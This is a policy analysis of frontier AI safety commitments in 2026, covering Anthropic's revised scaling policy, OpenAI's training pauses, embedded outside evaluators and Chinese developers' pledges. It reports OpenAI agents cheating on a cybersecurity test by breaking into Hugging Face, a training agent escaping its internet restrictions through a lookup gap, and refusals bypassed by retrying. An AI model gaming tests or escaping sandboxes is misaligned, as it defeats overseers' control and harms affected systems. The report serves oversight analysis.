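| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
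| Sabotage important systems from within | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring of it | A strong argument that it will not do so |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Security research, full logs of critical AI development, outside review | Security against states and against insiders, including the company's own chief executive |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it moved the most costly future ones, including Security Level 4, to the right-hand column. Security Level 4 is a standard from the research institute RAND meant to stop states from stealing a model.

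Two kinds of publication partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its public models and from some that only staff use, and explain why the company went ahead. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

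The new policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

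The meaning of "highly capable" therefore largely determines when Anthropic has promised to wait. Under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If capabilities would normally grow in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase. A July revision narrowed the second test. A model does not meet the revised test if AI only keeps progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed by half without AI's help.

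### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it abandoned the promise before any rival had forced the choice.

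The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whichever company would overtake it. Its rivals can make the same claim about themselves, and if they all believe it, none of them will stop. Gan's model also gives some reason for doubt, because in it a lab that slows down alone still makes catastrophe less likely. But the model assumes all labs are equally careful, so it leaves out the difference that Anthropic's argument depends on.

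Another reason is that a company has an incentive not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have required a formal safety case. It admitted that the capability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Anthropic had nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so in this case it did not use the ambiguity to avoid the work.

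Tests of biological knowledge were just as hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people. It also notes that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, is considered by RAND to be "currently not possible".

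Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on the broader ground that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to very burdensome steps that reduce risk only a little. In his view, Anthropic could not plausibly have protected its models from state-backed attackers within about two years without halting development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. A halt on ambiguous evidence might look like a false alarm and make later warnings less credible. Karnofsky also says he does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, whereas the policy's introduction cites "a collective action problem". If he is right, persuading rivals to make matching promises would help less than the policy implies.

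### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but came to approve of it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought that if it kept its promise to pause and then used the exception, it would be tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred an open change of policy. No other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic did in its new Risk Reports.

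Their main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They argue that breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have been a credible warning because of the sacrifice involved. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also argue that if Anthropic blames a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone, and that it could have made more promises of its own, such as a minimum safety budget.

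Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Since Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review and approve the reviewers. It has also narrowed internal access to complete reports, which now go to at least 200 employees rather than all staff with regular clearance. Staff with regular clearance now receive a version with a few omissions.

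### What other developers did next

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added their exceptions for competitors in 2025, so Anthropic's February decision could explain at most part of the weakening that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026.

OpenAI's conduct since February does not fit the fear well. In May it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties and leaves the older Preparedness Framework in force. In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new requirements for evidence-based safety arguments and for a review before a model passes from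 research to staff use and then to the public. These are additions, and OpenAI attributes the changes it began in August to its own models' behaviour. Zhu's comparison shows many weakened promises in Meta's and Microsoft's latest revisions, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's example influenced them.

### When a conditional promise helps

OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's old footnote was similar but allowed this even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", a limit Anthropic's footnote did not include.

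Even with a floor, clauses like these can let one careless company lower its rivals' standards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, four companies are at 8 and a fifth is at 3. If each of the four may drop to one point above the least careful rival, all four can fall to 4. The industry's average then falls from 7 to 3.8, although the fifth company has changed nothing. If that company later improves, such a clause doesn't require the others to restore their safeguards.

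Anthropic's policy used to begin with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, but it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because Anthropic then keeps the safeguards it started with. Its promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41%. The promise to match a single better safeguard is easier to trigger and so more likely to have an effect, but it covers only measures that are about as burdensome for Anthropic as for the rival.

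Conditional promises can still support cooperation, because a company that breaks ranks loses the restraint of the others. In the earlier example of costly restraint among five companies, each gets 3 if all comply, 4 if it alone refuses, and 0 once everyone has given up. Suppose they face this choice repeatedly, each complies only while the others do, and a company values the next round at *δ* times the present one. Complying is worthwhile if

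3/(1 − *δ*) > 4,

which means *δ* must be greater than 1/4. If the others take two rounds to notice a breach, *δ* must be greater than 1/2. If the company that breaks ranks also wins customers, so that it gets 12 instead of 4, the two figures rise to 3/4 and about 87%.

Such promises therefore work best when companies can observe one another quickly, care about later rounds and gain little from briefly breaking them. They also need every company that matters to take part. With one permanent outsider, the four companies that comply only break even, so threatening to end their restraint deters no one. AI developers do not meet these conditions well at present, since outsiders can rarely check a safeguard and a new model may bring a large commercial advantage. Admitting inspectors would help make safeguards easier to check.

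### How insiders describe the pressure

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

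The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They help set the pace, so their account of the pressure is well informed. It also suits them, because it makes continuing look unavoidable for any single company. Because signatories chose to take part, their number does not show what most of their colleagues think.

Their personal comments suggest some disagreement about what companies can do by themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved.

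### OpenAI stops alone, twice

A month later, OpenAI did pause part of its work unilaterally. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

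OpenAI promised in its framework to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). It instead let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter security, and kept many other jobs paused until they could meet the new requirements. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. This was still substantive adoption of a safety rule, since OpenAI accepted delays and expense. But the rule was its own and the pause protected its own systems, so OpenAI had more to gain than it would from a halt that mainly benefited others.

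Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Days earlier, it had argued that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had introduced such reports to make up for the promise it had dropped, and was now using one to argue for continuing. Its policy did not require it to match OpenAI, because its general promise to match a better safeguard excludes any duty to delay. Anthropic may have been right that its models did not need the same treatment. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping altogether.

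The second pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. OpenAI permanently ended that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

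The incident also tested the rules OpenAI had announced in August. Staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. By November OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

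No rival is known to have paused in response to the September incident. Google's new model matched GPT-6 Astra by the end of that month, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, though Google must have done most of the work on it earlier. OpenAI's next Astra model still ranked second in November, so a leader can apparently pause alone for a couple of weeks without falling far behind. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old promise might require a far longer halt.

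## Did rivals match the 2026 pledge to admit embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to admitting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. By the middle of November both companies had agreements with outside evaluators, but OpenAI's evaluators had much less access than Anthropic's.

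### A promise and a same-day reply

Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its own safety commitments and to report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, or whether models act as their developers intend, during and after training. Their access would be "ongoing" and "employee-like", which meant offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

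Altman replied on X that the commitment "is a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. This is unusually direct evidence of one company influencing another, because Altman repeated the phrase "employee-like access" and presented his promise as a response to Anthropic's. But the reply came too quickly to be explained by recruitment pressure, which Amodei usually credits. Altman also had a more immediate reason to agree, because OpenAI's own agents had caused one of the problems that led Amodei to write the essay.

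### OpenAI had already let outsiders in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examine the incident. They were initially given two days on site, then invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

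The team published its findings in August, before Amodei's pledge, so OpenAI did not need Anthropic's example to admit outsiders after a serious incident. The pledge added continuing access that did not require an incident first.

Continuing access matters because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also cannot reveal dangers that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had a stake in this conclusion.

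### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against it breaking into other systems.
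2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it risks criticism but no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Under the text, governments may later turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation in response to the summer's safety failures. Gan's model gave reason to expect that it would barely slow development.

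Several executives came to the White House but did not sign. Hindustan Times names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had both published frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so earlier voluntary commitments did not reliably predict whether a company would accept this one.

The third layer resembles Amodei's pledge but seems to require less. A company could apparently satisfy it by hiring an auditor who visits occasionally and reports privately to the board. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

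### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Like the auditors who certify companies to ISO 14001, Accenture is paid by the company it assesses, but it could lose other work from Anthropic as well as the evaluation.

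A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reported. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

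Anthropic seems to have negotiated these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had recently become more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access. The evaluators therefore probably helped set the standard that Anthropic's rivals would have to match.

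METR's terms are also the exception at Anthropic, which is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR is in the top tier. This meets Amodei's pledge, which promised employee-like access to one team, but readers will learn little about a new evaluator's access from an announcement unless Anthropic also names the tier.

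### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models).

| Assessor | Subject | Team and duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
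| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Covers one training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

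The publication rules leave the assessors some independence. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

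Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is taking no payment from OpenAI, so it is more financially independent of OpenAI than Accenture is of Anthropic. But OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The publishing ban is a serious limit because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on dangers that arise before release.

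OpenAI also controls what the assessors can learn from its staff. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

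If a company lets assessors interview only approved employees, they can miss a problem even if the company isn't trying to hide it. Suppose three of a company's 200 researchers know about a fault in its monitoring, and the company approves 20 researchers for interviews without considering who knows what. The chance that the assessors can speak freely to at least one of the three is only about 27%. Assessors might also find the fault by reading internal messages, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of OpenAI's assessors can use its internal Slack.

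### Do OpenAI's pilots keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes online as thezvi, argues that they do not. The assessments are short, the assessors cannot read Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker of its two commitments. He is still glad that the assessments are happening and considers all four assessors good choices.

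Two of the assessors' arrangements support his argument. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. It hopes for broader access next year, so it has little reason to offend OpenAI by understating what it has now. METR is an even better test because it works with both companies. At Anthropic it can examine models, incidents and safety practices, while at OpenAI it starts with a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Since the evaluator is the same, the difference more likely comes from what each company was willing to allow.

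OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and that they can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases.

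Altman set no deadline in September, so OpenAI could still keep the promise. But the lack of agreed standards is a weak excuse for the narrow terms, because OpenAI could have copied METR's terms at Anthropic, which had been public for a month when OpenAI announced its own. Following them, however, would have exposed trade secrets and internal disagreements to outsiders. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that judging a model's risks can require information the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

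OpenAI's programme is still more than nominal adoption. Apollo will examine whether models tried to subvert their safeguards while OpenAI's staff were using them, which outsiders could not learn by testing a released model. OpenAI has let outsiders check parts of its training and testing, but not whether it follows its own rules.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He also suspected another motive, because he had spent months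 warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He also said that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access. If his account is accurate, the access OpenAI offered auditors was falling short of Altman's promise within about three weeks.

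OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a statement to the Wall Street Journal in which the company said its investigation had confirmed the violations. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It said it was still committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership.

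These statements do not specify what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right. The dismissals could weaken the evaluations whichever is right. The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may well tell an assessor nothing. Korbak now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

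### The other signatories

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia endorsed outside assessment by signing the accord, but that did not amount to a promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay, but he outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

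It is unclear how far the four had carried out the accord by early December. A company can hire an external auditor and have the results sent only to its board, so a company that has announced nothing may still have acted. But other developers cannot learn from such an audit or respond to it, so it would not provide much of what Amodei wanted from evaluators.

### Anthropic's example, the incidents and the White House

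The idea of embedded evaluators reached OpenAI within hours. A looser promise of outside assessment had six signatories after 17 days. OpenAI took about nine weeks to produce its terms, which were weaker than Anthropic's. Several causes explain different parts of this response.

The security incidents came before the pledge and affected everyone. They led OpenAI to admit METR in the summer and gave Amodei one of his two reasons for the pledge. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and the accord's wording on models that break into other systems reflects them. Even without Anthropic's pledge, some developers would probably have invited outsiders in after these incidents, though perhaps only for single investigations.

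Anthropic's example best explains why Altman promised continuing, employee-like access on 12 September, since the White House accord came later. The White House's influence better explains why companies that had made no such promise signed the accord. Amodei's essay may also have influenced the accord, but ordinary corporate auditing also uses an internal check, an outside auditor and a board committee, so officials could have taken the idea from there.

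By November OpenAI had several reasons to go ahead with the assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. In the passage ITPro quotes, however, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the announcement. But if Balesni is right, assessors had been negotiating with OpenAI since about the start of October, so the lawsuit did not start the process.

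The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less. In September, the only public promise on embedded evaluators was the demanding one that Altman had copied from Anthropic. After the accord, OpenAI could cite a second commitment, shared with five other companies, that it could meet without giving anyone employee-level access.

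## Do smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers adopt the leaders' standards?

Smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers have signed many of the same commitments as the leaders and released some of the same kinds of tools. But by mid-2026 the most capable of them, including Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had not published a frontier safety framework. Later that year, two Chinese companies restricted a release on safety grounds, though probably not to follow a leading American developer's example.

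### Why these developers face a different choice

Much of the cost of meeting a safety standard is fixed. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs roughly the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% at one that earns $200 million. The benefits in customers and reputation probably grow with the size of the business, so a standard that pays for itself at Google may not at a start-up.

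Publishing a model's weights also makes many of the leaders' safeguards much less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. The table also includes an earlier safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data.

| Safeguard | While only the developer runs the model | After the developer publishes the weights |
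|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use and banning users | Covers every user | Covers only the developer's own service |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every request, and the developer can update them | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user finds a way around it | Others can often reverse it easily |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Makes the model less able | Still makes it less able, unless others train it further |
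| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

Some of the leaders' rules have no purpose for open-weight developers. Anthropic's framework requires strong security to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but a company that gives its model away has nothing to protect from theft. Its most important safety decisions come before release, when it chooses what to train the model on and whether to publish the weights. Such a company wins users through free downloads, so it would lose users by withholding the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba put Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

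The market pressure that Amodei describes may also be weak here. A developer in Beijing that hires mostly in China probably loses few recruits to Anthropic. Customers could have more influence, since Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But many of those customers choose Chinese models for their low prices. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A business that downloads the weights and runs the model itself may also have no contract with the developer in which to demand safeguards.

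### Smaller developers outside China

Mistral, a French developer, had promised at Seoul to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026, with a score of 0.33, and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk.

Mistral has been more willing to release a safety tool than to promise to withhold dangerous models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works on a similar principle. Shieldstral is useful to Mistral's customers, but a promise to withhold models could stop the company from publishing its best work.

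Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, published a framework, but it scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared. It mentions a role like a chief risk officer but doesn't describe the job in detail. Small size does not fully explain the low score, since G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind.

Writing a safety framework now takes little work. METR (2025) released a public-domain template with example wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that still has no framework is therefore more likely to be avoiding the obligations, or to see no benefit in them, than to lack the staff to write one.

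Small developers had a different complaint in August 2026, when the White House and the largest AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government a model to test for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that officials discussed them with only a handful of companies in the room. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

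Open-weight models appear to be outside the government's voluntary review. Avoiding the review could help their developers catch up, but some feared that customers would treat it as a seal of approval and move to closed models. Others did not know whether they could submit a model. Small companies also can hardly adopt a standard that they are not allowed to read.

### What Chinese developers signed

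Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), and MiniMax also signed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

Far more companies signed a domestic version. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, joined the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up safety teams. The commitments also include a promise to study risks from AI agents and publish the findings.

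Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the Seoul commitments, found similar and sometimes identical language, and concluded that the commitments probably inspired it directly. This is good evidence that the leaders' ideas reached China, though through a summit that governments organised.

The Chinese text did not adopt the hardest part of the Seoul commitments, which was defining unacceptable risks and what to do if a model reached them. It has more on data security and open-source projects but does not focus on such red lines. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted AI to boost the economy, may have considered them too restrictive.

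Chinese companies also had a domestic reason to sign. China's industry ministry guides the alliance that organised the commitments, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expected these commitments to become rules too would have signed them even without knowing about Anthropic's policy. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

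That month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to copy. Like the leaders' frameworks, it includes thresholds, safeguards and governance rules. Developers who follow it are also meant to predict a model's abilities before they build it and to keep checking for risks after release.

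The laboratory first reported on applying the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and deception. For each risk, the laboratory considered where someone would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of the model's abilities would help them. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in a February 2026 report with the same title.

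A year after the framework appeared, however, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework of their own. It attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and described their deference to the government as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. As with METR's template, a free text was not enough to get these companies to produce their own frameworks.

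The leaders' ideas about safety may be spreading faster among specialists than in company policy. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report, as did people from SaferAI and the University of Cambridge. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, as the leaders' frameworks do. Its recommendations do not bind the contributors' employers.

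### What they publish with their models

DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but retrying a few times got past the refusals. Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about how often its models misbehave, according to the Future of Life Institute, and divides safety work between its model team and its security team.

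Outside tests could put pressure on these companies if the public knew which models had failed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has found high risks in Chinese models, but *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the academy's published results are anonymous. This anonymity keeps customers from identifying and avoiding careless developers, which was also the weakness of the chemical industry's code.

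Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework for the model. When SaferAI then tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it may resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models do.

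Two months later, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security companies got access first. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

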